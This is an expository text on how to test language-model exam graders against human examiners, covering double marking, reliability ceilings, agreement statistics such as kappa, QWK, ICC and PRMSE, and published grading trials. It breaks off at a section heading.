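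Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately skipped examiner training because it would have removed the differences they wanted to study. Course staff who want to test a model against an agreed standard should train their examiners first. To find out how much their ordinary marking varies, they should measure it before the training.

At least two examiners should then mark every answer without seeing each other's marks or the model's. Murphy (1979) found that re-marks correlated with the original marks at around 0.95 when the scripts still carried those marks and comments, and at about 0.85 when he had removed them. A university's existing second marks may not be independent, because the second marker in ordinary double marking can see the first marker's grade, according to *Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments*.

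Massey and Foulkes, whom Meadows and Billington also cite, argue that independent marking isn't good in itself, because an examiner who knows how a colleague marked a script has more information and may reach a fairer mark. That is a reasonable argument about a student's result, but measuring how often examiners disagree requires marks they gave independently. A test set can include both independent and agreed marks if the examiners mark independently first and discuss the scripts afterwards.

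Each examiner should mark one question at a time, in a different random order from the other examiner, so that the same good answer doesn't always come before the same average one. Splitting a student's script between markers by question also reduces the effect of any one marker's habits, according to *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research* from NFER, a British educational research foundation. To check whether an examiner's standard has drifted, the teacher can put some early answers back into the pile near the end. Exam boards do something similar with "seeds", scripts that senior examiners have already marked, to measure how far a marker is from an agreed standard. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes how boards place seeds at random intervals among each marker's scripts, without the marker knowing that they have already been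 marked.

The examiners then have to settle their differences. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Estonia does this for its national school-leaving essay. Each essay gets the mean of two blind marks, and a third examiner is added if the two differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third examiner and seven needed a fourth. A 30% threshold is too wide for a test set because it would miss a one-mark difference on a four-mark question, which may be what the teacher wants to study.

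Averaging without discussion works only if the examiners broadly agree. Meadows and Billington warn that examiners whose marks correlate below about 0.30 are probably judging different things, and that averaging their marks may bunch students in the middle. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), from a British association for university teaching, describes a psychology programme in which adding second markers made marking less reliable. Discussion may not change the marks much, since the marks Dracup's examiners agreed on were almost identical to simple averages, but it does reveal why the examiners disagreed. For each disputed answer, the teacher should record whether the cause was a slip, a misreading, a difference in severity or a gap in the criteria.

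The agreed mark should go in a new column and not replace the original marks, which are needed to calculate how reliable the examiners were.

### The ceiling on agreement

Unreliable marks limit how well any grader can score against them. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment of the problem, writes an examiner's mark as

X = T + E

where T is the true mark and E is a random error unrelated to it. Here the true mark means roughly what the average would be if very many such examiners marked the answer. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from T:

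reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If two examiners make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their marks equals the reliability of a single examiner's marks, so course staff can estimate that reliability from their own double marking.

Now imagine a flawless grader that always returns T. Its marks vary together with the examiner's only through T, so the covariance of T and X is simply var(T). The correlation is therefore

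var(T) / √(var(T) × var(X)) = √(var(T) / var(X)) = √reliability

If the examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.60, a flawless grader's marks correlate with them at √0.60, or about 0.77. The correlation falls short of 1 entirely because of the examiner's errors.

Averaging two examiners' marks leaves T unchanged and halves the error variance. If T accounts for 0.60 of the original variance and error for 0.40, the average has a reliability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, and the ceiling rises to about 0.87.

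| Examiners averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation for a flawless grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Adding a second examiner improves reliability more than adding any later one. Lucas also found this in 1971, when six examiners marked the same 44 biology scripts. In another biology trial, four teachers' marks for essay answers correlated at 0.64. The sums of two teachers' marks correlated at 0.84, somewhat above the 0.78 that the formula predicts.

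The ceiling is higher than the correlation between two examiners, and the two are easily confused. If examiners correlate with each other at 0.60, a model that also reaches 0.60 is about as good as one more examiner, and a flawless model would reach 0.77. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had only single moderated marks, so they used published correlations between examiners of 0.47 to 0.93 and called them both a benchmark and a ceiling. By the formula, the ceilings for those correlations would be 0.69 and 0.96. Their range also omits Laming's worse year, for which the ceiling would be between 0.36 and 0.61.

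The calculation depends on the two examiners' errors being independent. If both examiners reward long answers, that habit raises the correlation between their marks and is counted as part of the true mark. A model can also exceed the ceiling if it has learned the habits of the examiner it is tested against, because it reproduces some of that examiner's error (E) as well as the true mark (T).

### Comparing the model with a second examiner

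A fairer test than raw agreement is whether the model differs from an examiner more than a second examiner does. For each answer, the teacher records how many marks apart examiners A and B are, and how many marks the model is from each of them, then averages these three differences over all the answers. If the examiners differ by 0.8 marks on average and the model differs from each of them by about 0.8, it disagrees with them no more than they disagree with each other.

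The comparison has to treat the model and the examiners alike. Karjus and colleagues measured the models' distance from the mean of two examiners' marks and compared it with each examiner's distance from the same mean. But each examiner's own mark counts for half of that mean. If the examiners give 6 and 8, each is only one mark from the mean, although they are two marks apart. If three graders have independent errors of equal size, the third grader's typical distance from the mean of the other two is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as either of theirs, so a model as accurate as the examiners would look much less accurate.

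Another of their measures favours the model. They count its total as within the human range if it falls between two sums, one of the lower examiner's mark on each of the nine criteria and one of the higher. If two examiners differ by one point on eight criteria, four in each direction, their totals are the same, but this range is eight points wide on a 27-point scale. With three examiners, the teacher can avoid both problems by leaving out each examiner in turn and comparing that examiner's marks and the model's with the average of the other two.

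Passing this test means little if the examiners agree poorly. In Laming's worse year, a model could have matched a second examiner even if its marks were a very poor measure of the answers' quality.

### The 2024 re-grading study

*Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error* (Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind, from IU International University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The team trained an open-source language model on the university's marked exam answers. The model and human tutors then re-marked 1,600 other answers, 100 from each of 16 courses, without seeing the official marks. Four tutors each marked four courses.

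The model's marks were closer to the official marks than the tutors' were. The median difference was 11% of the available marks for the model and 20% for the tutors, and the mean difference was 18.3 percentage points for the model and 28.9 for the tutors. The model was closer in 15 courses, and the only exception was an introduction to the law of obligations. The researchers concluded that the model was more consistent than humans.

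The design supports a narrower conclusion, because the model had a better chance than the tutors to learn the local grading standard. The model had trained on marks from the same university, possibly including marks for other questions from the same courses. The tutors were qualified in their subjects but had never graded exams in those courses, and most reference answers didn't show how to divide the points.

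Some of the tutors' marks also seem to reflect more than differences of judgement. In at least 5% of cases, one of the tutor and the official examiner gave full marks and the other gave zero. When the researchers excluded six courses with extreme re-graders, the tutors' mean difference fell to 22.1 points and the model's to 17.7. With marks expressed as a share of the points available, the correlation with the official marks was then 0.59 for the tutors and 0.60 for the model. The model was therefore hardly better than the tutors at ranking answers on the remaining courses, so its advantage there probably came mostly from matching the severity and spread of the official marks.

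Nobody adjudicated the disagreements, so the study can't show whether the official mark, the tutor or the model was right. Its result also doesn't apply to a prompted model that has never seen the university's marks. The researchers recommended starting modestly, by having the model check human marks and flag large differences for a person to review.

### When the examiner is wrong

If examiners make this many errors, agreeing with them may be the wrong target. A model that catches a misconception the examiner missed is marked as wrong, and would score higher if it repeated the examiner's mistake. Such mistakes do get through. In Estonia, 58 of the 96 appeals in 2024 (60%) raised the student's score, even though at least two examiners had marked each essay blind. The rate for all essays is surely lower, because the students who appealed had reason to expect a higher mark, but a recent audit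 of a handwritten university exam also found errors in the human marking.

Expert adjudication can test how much of the disagreement comes from the model's errors. Senior examiners who took no part in the first marking re-mark the disputed answers, then see the two earlier marks in random order, without knowing which came from the model. The teacher should remove the model's justification, because a fluent explanation may persuade the examiners where the mark alone would not.

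The adjudicators also need a random sample of answers on which the model and the examiner agreed. If they review only disagreements, every correction in the model's favour raises its measured accuracy, while errors that the model and the examiner share stay hidden. For example, both may have given full marks to the fluent but wrong answer about p-values.

Examiners sometimes disagree without either being wrong, so adjudicators can't settle every case by finding an error. On the disputed Thai answers, a majority vote would have treated the strict examiner's reading as a mistake, although the regulation allowed it. When two marks are defensible under the criteria, the person responsible for the course has to choose a rule, add it to the criteria and have the affected answers marked again. Until then, the test set should list both marks as acceptable.

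## Calculating agreement between the model and the examiners

Once an examiner and the model have marked the same answers, the teacher has two columns of numbers to compare. Depending on the statistic used, the teacher could truthfully report 100% agreement or an agreement of 0.40 for the same two columns.

Suppose 100 students answer a question worth two marks.

| Examiner's mark | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Total |
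|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 65 | 20 | 100 |

In the formulas below, h is the examiner's mark for an answer, m is the model's mark for the same answer, and d = m − h.

### Counting and averaging the differences

Exact agreement is the share of answers where d = 0, which here is (10 + 40 + 15) / 100 = 65%. A student can read it as the chance that the model gives the same mark as the examiner. But it treats a one-mark difference the same as a two-mark difference, and it falls as the scale gets longer. On a 100-point scale, even two careful examiners seldom give the same mark.

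Adjacent agreement is the share of answers where the marks differ by at most one step. Here it is 100%, but a grader that gave every answer one mark would also reach 100%, so the figure is nearly worthless on a scale this short. Corsi and colleagues define adjacency differently, counting two marks as adjacent if they are within three points on a 100-point scale.

Mean absolute error (MAE) gives the typical size of a miss, in marks:

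MAE = mean of |d| = 35 / 100 = 0.35

Its close relative, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is √(mean of d²), or 0.59 here, and counts large misses more heavily. Neither shows the direction of the errors. For that the teacher needs the bias:

bias = mean of d = (15 − 20) / 100 = −0.05

The model gave 15 answers a mark too many and 20 a mark too few, so it was very slightly harsh overall. It also compressed the range of marks, giving an average of 0.5 to answers the examiner marked 0 and an average of 1.5 to those the examiner marked 2. These errors nearly cancel in the overall bias, so the teacher should calculate the bias separately for each of the examiner's marks.

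Even a flawless grader would show a little of this pattern, because it would give higher marks to the answers that an examiner wrongly marked zero. A second examiner's average mark on the same answers shows how much of the pattern comes from these errors.

### Why correlation misses harshness

The correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line:

r = cov(h, m) / (sd(h) × sd(m))

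Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two marks vary together, and sd is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For the 100 answers, r = 0.245 / (0.70 × 0.59) = 0.59.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, which doesn't have to be the line where both marks are equal. If an examiner gives four answers 4, 6, 8 and 10 marks and the model gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, although every mark is two lower. It is also 1 if the model gives 5, 6, 7 and 8, which halves the gaps between marks. Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of marks, is also 1 in both cases. Correlation is suitable when course staff only need to know whether the model puts answers in the right order, for example to choose scripts for a second look.

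### Correcting for chance

Two graders who mark carelessly will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise if each grader kept the same overall proportions of marks but handed them out at random:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the exact agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the examiner gives 20% of answers a mark of 0 and the model gives 15% a mark of 0, so by chance both would give 0 to the same answer in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases. The same calculation gives 32.5% for one mark and 6% for two, and adding the three gives a Pe of 0.415. Po is 0.65, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.415) / (1 − 0.415) = 0.40.

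Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A grader that ignored the answers and always gave a mark of 1 would agree exactly with the examiner on 50% of these answers, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa counts every disagreement equally. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts it by its square, so a miss by two marks costs four times as much as a miss by one:

QWK = 1 − (mean of d²) / (mean of d² if the same marks were paired at random)

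In the example, the mean of d² is 0.35 for the actual pairs. For random pairs, it is var(h) + var(m) + bias², where var is the variance (the standard deviation squared). This is 0.49 + 0.3475 + 0.0025 = 0.84, so QWK is 1 − 0.35 / 0.84 = 0.58. For the grader that always gives 1, the mean of d² is 0.50 for both actual and random pairs, so QWK is 0. Many papers write the formula with a table of weights, which gives the same result.

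Both kappas depend on how the marks are spread as well as on how often the graders agree. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, compare two sets of 200 yes-or-no judgements with 180 agreements each. When the agreements are split evenly, 90 and 90, kappa is 0.80. When they are split 170 to 10, it is 0.44, because two graders who nearly always say yes would often agree by chance. An easy question that most students answer perfectly can therefore have a low kappa even though the model rarely makes a mistake. In a more extreme example, two raters agree on more than 99% of 1,000 essays, but QWK is 0.49 because nearly all the essays have the same mark.

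QWK also changes with the scale. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater gives 1, 2 and 3, another gives 2, 1 and 3, and their QWK is 0.50. If both raters change their last mark from 3 to 4, QWK rises to almost 0.79, even though the two disagreements are the same. The scale also made a difference on a task with real essays, where a scoring model reached a QWK of 0.675 when the target was the average of two human scores and 0.702 when it was their sum.

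Corsi and colleagues also report a normalised QWK, which divides QWK by the highest value possible given how often each grader used each mark. For the 100 answers, that maximum is 0.82 and the normalised QWK is 0.71. The normalised QWK mainly measures whether the model puts the answers in the right order, since it doesn't penalise the model for using the middle mark too often. It can explain a low QWK but shouldn't replace it.

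Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, the balance of marks and the score range. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, whose estimate of chance agreement falls when marks cluster on one value, whereas kappa's rises. This fixes the problem with easy questions, but AC2 with quadratic weights again fails to distinguish the model in the example from the grader that always gives 1, since both score 0.79. A course that reports AC2 should therefore also report QWK.

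### ICC, Lin's concordance and the Bland-Altman plot

Where marks run to ten or 100, most courses would treat them as measurements and not as categories. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), named after a different Lin from the author of the rubric study, penalises a correlation for differences in average and in spread:

CCC = 2 cov(h, m) / (var(h) + var(m) + bias²)

For the harsh grader that took two marks off everyone, the correlation was 1 but the CCC is 10 / 14 = 0.71. For the 100 answers, the CCC is 0.49 / 0.84 = 0.58, the same as QWK. The two formulas are algebraically the same on an evenly spaced scale, provided that the variances are calculated by dividing by the number of answers and not by one less. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses the CCC as an approximation to QWK and reports an average gap of 0.005 in simulations. The CCC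 is therefore hard to interpret for the same reasons as QWK.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) asks how much of the variation in marks comes from the answers. It has several forms. The one that suits a comparison of marks, ICC(2,1), counts a difference in severity as an error:

ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) MSE + (k / n)(MSC − MSE))

Here n is the number of answers and k is the number of graders. The three mean squares measure the variation between answers (MSR), the variation between graders (MSC) and the remaining variation (MSE). In the example they are 0.670, 0.125 and 0.176, which gives an ICC of 0.59.

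The choice of ICC form can affect the result more than the choice of model. Jade and Yartsev calculated six ICCs from the same set of mechanical ventilation marks. The three for a single marker were 0.086, 0.201 and 0.269. The highest of these excludes any constant difference in severity, but it is still low because the gap between ChatGPT's mark and the examiner's also varied widely from answer to answer. The other three reach 0.424, but they estimate the reliability of the average of ChatGPT's and the examiner's marks, so that figure is a poor measure of ChatGPT marking alone.

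An ICC can also fall although the graders disagree no more than before. In simplified form,

ICC = var(answers) / (var(answers) + var(error))

If the error variance is 0.25 and the variance between answers is 2.25, the ICC is 0.90. If the next class's answers are much closer in quality, with a variance of only 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.50 with the same errors. Lin found the same effect on six questions whose sources published no marking criteria, where the ICC between models was 0.466, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 on the other questions. The models' marks for the same answer differed by 0.080 of full marks on average, about as much as on most of the other questions. But the models gave all the answers to those six questions nearly the same mark, with about a fifth of the usual spread.

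Blank scripts and perfect ones are easy to mark, so adding them to a test raises the ICC. Lin therefore left the blank and official answer sheets out of the calculation. Rounding can also raise agreement, since marks of 1.7 and 2.3 both become 2. Lin calculated agreement before and after rounding and found no difference.

A Bland-Altman plot avoids compressing everything into one coefficient. For each answer, the teacher plots the difference d against the average of the two marks, then draws a line at the bias and two more at

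bias ± 1.96 × sd(d)

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall between the outer lines, called the limits of agreement. A band of points that slopes downwards from left to right is a sign of compression. For the ventilation answers, the limits calculated from the reported bias and standard deviation are −5.21 and 2.52 marks out of ten. Jade and Yartsev had set one mark either way as the acceptable difference, and more than 60% of ChatGPT's marks fell outside it. The plot is less useful for a two-mark question, where the points overlap in a few places and the table of marks shows more.

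| Measure | Model in the example | Grader that always gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 65% | 50% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 100% |
| MAE | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Bias | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.59 | undefined |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0 |
| QWK and CCC | 0.58 | 0 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.59 | 0 |
| AC2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

### How uncertain the figures are

Another 100 students would produce a different table. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that are plausible given the data. It runs from about 55% to 74% for the exact agreement of 65%, from roughly 0.46 to 0.71 for the QWK of 0.58, and from −0.17 to 0.07 for the bias. Because the bias interval includes zero, the test can't show whether the model is harsh or lenient.

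For most of these statistics, the bootstrap is the easiest way to get an interval. A program draws 100 answers at random from the 100, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates QWK for the new set, repeats both steps at least a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single answers is only valid if the answers are independent, and exam answers seldom are. A student's unusual way of writing may cause the model to make errors on every question, and a gap in the criteria may affect every answer to one question. Suppose the 100 answers come from 20 students who each answered five questions, and the model's errors on two answers by the same student correlate at 0.3. The standard formula for clustered data then divides the number of answers by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so they carry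 about as much information as 45 independent answers. The interval for exact agreement widens to about 51–79%.

The remedy is to draw whole students, each with all their answers. This shows how the result might change with next year's students on the same exam. If the teacher wants to use the grader on new questions, they should draw whole questions, as Lin did. With 24 questions, the interval for an ICC of 0.922 between six models ran from 0.815 to 0.966. Three questions are too few for this, so the teacher of a three-question exam should report each question separately and make no claim about new ones.

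To compare two prompts or models, the program should draw the same answers for both and calculate the difference for each draw, because a hard set of answers lowers both results. Corsi and colleagues did this with 1,000 draws, but they drew individual pieces of student work, and their 761 pieces came from only 87 assignments. If the models found some assignments harder to mark than others, the intervals are probably too narrow.

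### Thresholds in use

Many papers interpret kappa with labels from Landis and Koch. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of argumentative essays, applies nearly the same labels to QWK, even though it notes that QWK is sensitive to the scale and distribution of scores. The labels are unrelated to how much a wrong mark harms a student. They also depend on the statistic, since agreement in the 100-answer example is fair by kappa, moderate by QWK, and could be called substantial if the labels were applied to AC2. Vach (2023) warns against applying them to AC1, the unweighted version of AC2.

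The testing industry's rules come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who wrote them for automated scores that complement human scores in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memorandum from the American testing organisation ETS, give the figures in common use:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human of at least 0.70;
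- a QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans;
- a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the bias divided by the standard deviation of the marks, of less than 0.15.

The model in the example has an SMD of −0.05 / 0.70 = −0.07, so it passes that rule, but it fails the rules on QWK and correlation. If two examiners had a QWK of 0.65 with each other, the model would also pass the rule on the gap between machine and human.

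The 0.70 threshold is based on correlation. A correlation of 0.7, squared, is 0.49, so the machine's scores account for about half the variation in human scores. The same threshold is used for QWK, although this reasoning applies only to correlation. Doewes and colleagues object that a scoring model can pass or fail because of how the human marks are combined. The essay task where QWK rose from 0.675 to 0.702 is an example. The threshold also doesn't account for the examiners' reliability. If one examiner's marks have a reliability below 0.49, even a perfect grader should correlate with them at less than 0.70.

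Uto replaces the fixed number with a target calculated from the examiners' marks. If the reliability of one examiner's marks is R1 and that of two examiners' average is R2, a model as accurate as one more examiner should have a QWK with that average of about

√(R1 × R2)

provided that its marks have the same mean and spread as the average. With reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.75, the target is 0.67, so the industry's rule would reject a model that marks as well as an examiner. In a public collection of essays by learners of English, the average QWK between two raters was 0.50, the target for a model as accurate as a rater was 0.58, and the ceiling for a flawless one was 0.82.

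Casabianca and colleagues examine a measure that ETS researchers had proposed earlier, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It removes the examiner's random error from the comparison and measures how well the machine predicts T, the true mark from the previous section:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean of (m − T)²) / var(T)

T can't be observed directly, but double marking provides an estimate of the examiners' error. Suppose two examiners' marks in the 100-answer example correlate at 0.70. Then 0.343 of the examiner's variance of 0.49 comes from differences in true marks, and 0.147 comes from error. Subtracting this 0.147 from the mean of d², which was 0.35, gives the model a mean squared error of 0.203 against T. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.203 / 0.343 = 0.41, so the model's squared error is 41% lower than it would be if every answer got the average mark.

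To find out what PRMSE is sufficient, Casabianca and colleagues worsened the machine scores for one question in an English test taken by 11,532 school students. With the original machine scores, 98.8% of students on a shortened version of the test were placed in the same performance level as with human scores. When PRMSE fell below 0.70, that share fell to about 90% in some versions. They suggest 0.70 as a minimum unless other evidence supports the scores, and say that between 0.70 and about 0.95, whether the scores are good enough depends on how they will be used. The 0.70 threshold is only a starting point, because it comes from one question on one test. But PRMSE can reveal problems that the older measures miss. Casabianca and colleagues had seen a question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 whose PRMSE was only 0.25.

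Large testing programmes check agreement in several ways rather than relying on a single cut-off. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a report on the scoring of almost 9.7 million school answers, gives exact agreement, QWK and SMD for its scoring engine. It compares these with the agreement between human markers and breaks the engine's results down by student group.

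### Testing whether the model can replace an examiner

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with a second examiner into a statistical test. The test requires at least three people who have each judged the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model's or that person's judgement is closer to the others'. A tie counts as a win for both. The model beats a person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work. If the model beats at least half the people, the test justifies using it in their place.

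The result depends heavily on ε. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the model is closer to the other examiners on 10, the left-out examiner is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 85% and the examiner's is 90%. With ε = 0.2, the model beats this examiner, although the examiner was closer more often. Ties are common when a question is worth only two or three marks, so course staff should choose ε before they see the results.

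In many courses, no three examiners have marked all the same answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) requires three human marks for each answer, but the three examiners can differ from answer to answer. The program draws a random set of answers with three human marks each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. Then it replaces one mark per answer with the model's and calculates alpha again. After many repetitions, the model passes if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that replacing a human mark with the model's increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among the examiners is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and must stay below 0.33, so alpha with the model must stay above 0.67.

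Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting techniques for each model. About 100 items were often enough. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, a very low standard for exam marks.

Either test is clearer than a verbal label, but both assess only the model's average performance. If three answers in 100 contain the fluent misconception about p-values, a model could give all three full marks and still pass. If a course has only two examiners, its staff can apply the same idea to the average differences described in the previous section. They decide in advance how much larger the average difference between the model and the examiners may be than the average difference between the two examiners, say 0.1 marks.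 They then resample students and check that the whole 95% interval for the excess lies below that limit.

### What to report

A report on a grader should contain at least:

- the number of students, questions and answers, and how many examiners marked each answer independently;
- for each question, the full table of the examiner's marks against the model's, or a Bland-Altman plot if the scale is long;
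- exact agreement, and the share of answers where the marks differ by more than a tolerance that the course fixed beforehand;
- MAE, and the bias both overall and at each of the examiner's marks;
- QWK or, for long scales, the ICC, with its form;
- the same figures for one examiner against another, and for a grader that gives every answer the commonest mark;
- 95% intervals, with a note of whether the program resampled students or questions.

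A report with room for only the table of marks or the agreement statistics should include the table, because readers can calculate the statistics from it. They couldn't tell from a QWK of 0.58 alone that half of the best answers lost a mark.

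## How closely models match examiners on short answers and exam problems

In trials published between 2024 and 2026, agreement between models and examiners ranges from barely above chance to higher than agreement between two examiners. Some of this spread reflects improvements in the models, because the oldest trials used models that have long since been replaced. But results also vary between trials that used models of the same generation, so the type of question and the design of the test matter too.

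### Short answers in prose

The worst result comes from the mechanical ventilation course, where ChatGPT's marks averaged 1.34 points out of ten below the expert's and the lowest intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.086. Jade and Yartsev gave ChatGPT the examiner's criteria unchanged and had it mark 557 answers that 215 students had written about three clinical cases between 2020 and 2024.

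Agreement varied with the type of criteria. ICC(2,1) was 0.20 for checklists, 0.08 for items with a described scale of quality, and below 0.05 for items that asked students to analyse or evaluate. One of the items in this last group offers four marks for explaining how the evidence supports the student's choice of rescue techniques, but doesn't list the evidence. Jade and Yartsev call the model ChatGPT 4o but give its technical name as gpt-4-turbo, an older model.

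An earlier trial had better results on questions with an answer key. Grévisse (2024), in *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro mark 2,288 answers from twelve courses at the University of Luxembourg. Grévisse used only the 82 open questions, out of 196 in the exams, that had a reference answer or criteria. One teacher had marked each answer. On average, GPT-4 gave 65% of the available marks and the teachers gave 68%.

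Despite that small gap, both models compressed marks toward the middle of the scale. They typically gave a third of the marks to answers that the teacher had given zero, and they often took marks off answers that the teacher considered perfect. GPT-4's full marks were fairly trustworthy, since the teacher had also given full marks in 91% of those cases, compared with 72% for Gemini.

*Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and LLaMA 3.3 on 232 answers from a university course. The criteria followed Bloom's taxonomy, which orders skills from remembering and understanding up to evaluating and creating. The models' QWK with the human raters' consensus marks was between 0.585 and 0.640, and the correlation was about 0.66. The raters' ICC was between 0.667 and 0.800. By the ceiling formula, a flawless grader should correlate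 with the consensus at 0.82 or more, so the raters' inconsistency explains only part of the difference between the models' marks and the consensus. Agreement was lower on criteria higher in the taxonomy, as it was in the ventilation course on criteria that were less like checklists.

Newer models have replaced every model in these three trials, so the figures don't show what a course would get today. There is less evidence on recent models and prose answers. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 reached an encouraging concordance of 0.81 with a tutor, but that figure comes from only 37 school economics questions.

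### Code marked by two examiners

Two computing exams at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia allow a fairer comparison, because two people marked every script independently. On the computer vision exam, worth 35 points, the two examiners' totals differed by 2.61 points on average, ranging from 0.85 for one pair of examiners to 3.55 for another. Habibullah and colleagues had the models mark one question at a time, with the criteria and a reference solution in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was 1.64 points from the examiners' average.

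Averaging cancels some of the examiners' errors, so comparing 1.64 with 2.61 makes the model look better than it is. The researchers also measured each model's distance from each examiner separately. Gemini 3 Flash was still 0.54 points closer to the examiners than they were to each other. GPT-5.5 was about level with a human examiner and Claude Opus 5 was 1.13 points worse, though both ran with extended reasoning switched off.

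On the second exam, in machine learning, 1,038 students answered questions worth about 65 points. Scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were all closer to the examiners' average than the examiners' scores were to each other. But across 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accuracy on this exam was unrelated to accuracy on the first. A university therefore can't choose a grading model based on another course's results, even within the same department.

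Fine-tuning on marked answers from the course can make up for using a weaker model. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. Before fine-tuning, all five were worse than a human examiner on both exams. Afterwards, none was worse than the examiner and most were better, on scripts from students whose answers were not used in training.

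### Handwritten mathematics and physics

Most exam problems in mathematics and physics are still answered on paper, so the model also has to read handwriting. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested such grading on 1,752 scripts from the June 2026 entrance exam for engineering students at UCLouvain in Belgium. For each question, the model received an image of the answer and a list of criteria, and decided whether the answer met each criterion. Ordinary code then added up the points. The researchers had made the examiners' criteria more explicit and tested the wording on at most five scripts per question.

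| Exam | Scripts | Correlation, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average error, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average error, GLM 5.3 Flash | Same pass or fail result, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 435 | 0.97 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 92% |
| Analysis | 437 | 0.94 | 5.6% | 11.8% | 89% |
| Algebra | 438 | 0.94 | 6.0% | 9.5% | 89% |
| Trigonometry | 442 | 0.92 | 7.1% | 12.8% | 85% |

Errors are percentages of the full scale. Gemini's bias was small, between −3.4% and +1.1%. GLM, an open-weight model, was nearly as accurate as Gemini in geometry, but its error in analysis was about twice as large. Even Gemini's pass or fail results differed from the examiners' on about one trigonometry script in seven. Nearly all the pass or fail disagreements were on scripts within 1.5 points of the pass mark.

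Schaus and Ronval then checked by hand the scripts where Gemini and the examiners disagreed most, and found that the model was sometimes right. In the marking software, the option for a fully correct answer could sit next to the option for no answer, and examiners had occasionally clicked the wrong one and given full marks to a blank response. When students reviewed their scripts, they generally noticed slips that had lost them marks, and the examiners corrected these. The slips left in the data therefore mostly favour students, which makes an accurate grader look slightly harsh. Schaus and Ronval attribute a "non-negligible share" of the remaining gap to human error, but they checked only the largest disagreements and don't report how many such cases they found.

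A model's totals can correlate highly with examiners' totals even when the two often disagree on individual questions. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark 520 submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and from a university exam in quantum mechanics. GPT-5.5 was too generous overall. Its totals correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, but on the 7,058 question parts it gave the official mark only 63% of the time and was more than one point away in 13% of cases.

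After studying the disagreements, the researchers clarified the criteria for three questions and told the model to work page by page and note where it found the evidence for each mark. The model then marked everything again. Exact agreement rose to 70%, and the average error on the quantum mechanics totals fell from 9.4% to 3.8% of the available marks. In the second round, 34 of the 40 quantum mechanics students would have received the same course grade, and the other six a grade one step away. The researchers revised the instructions after seeing results on the same scripts, so a new exam might show a smaller improvement.

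### The same exam with three generations of system

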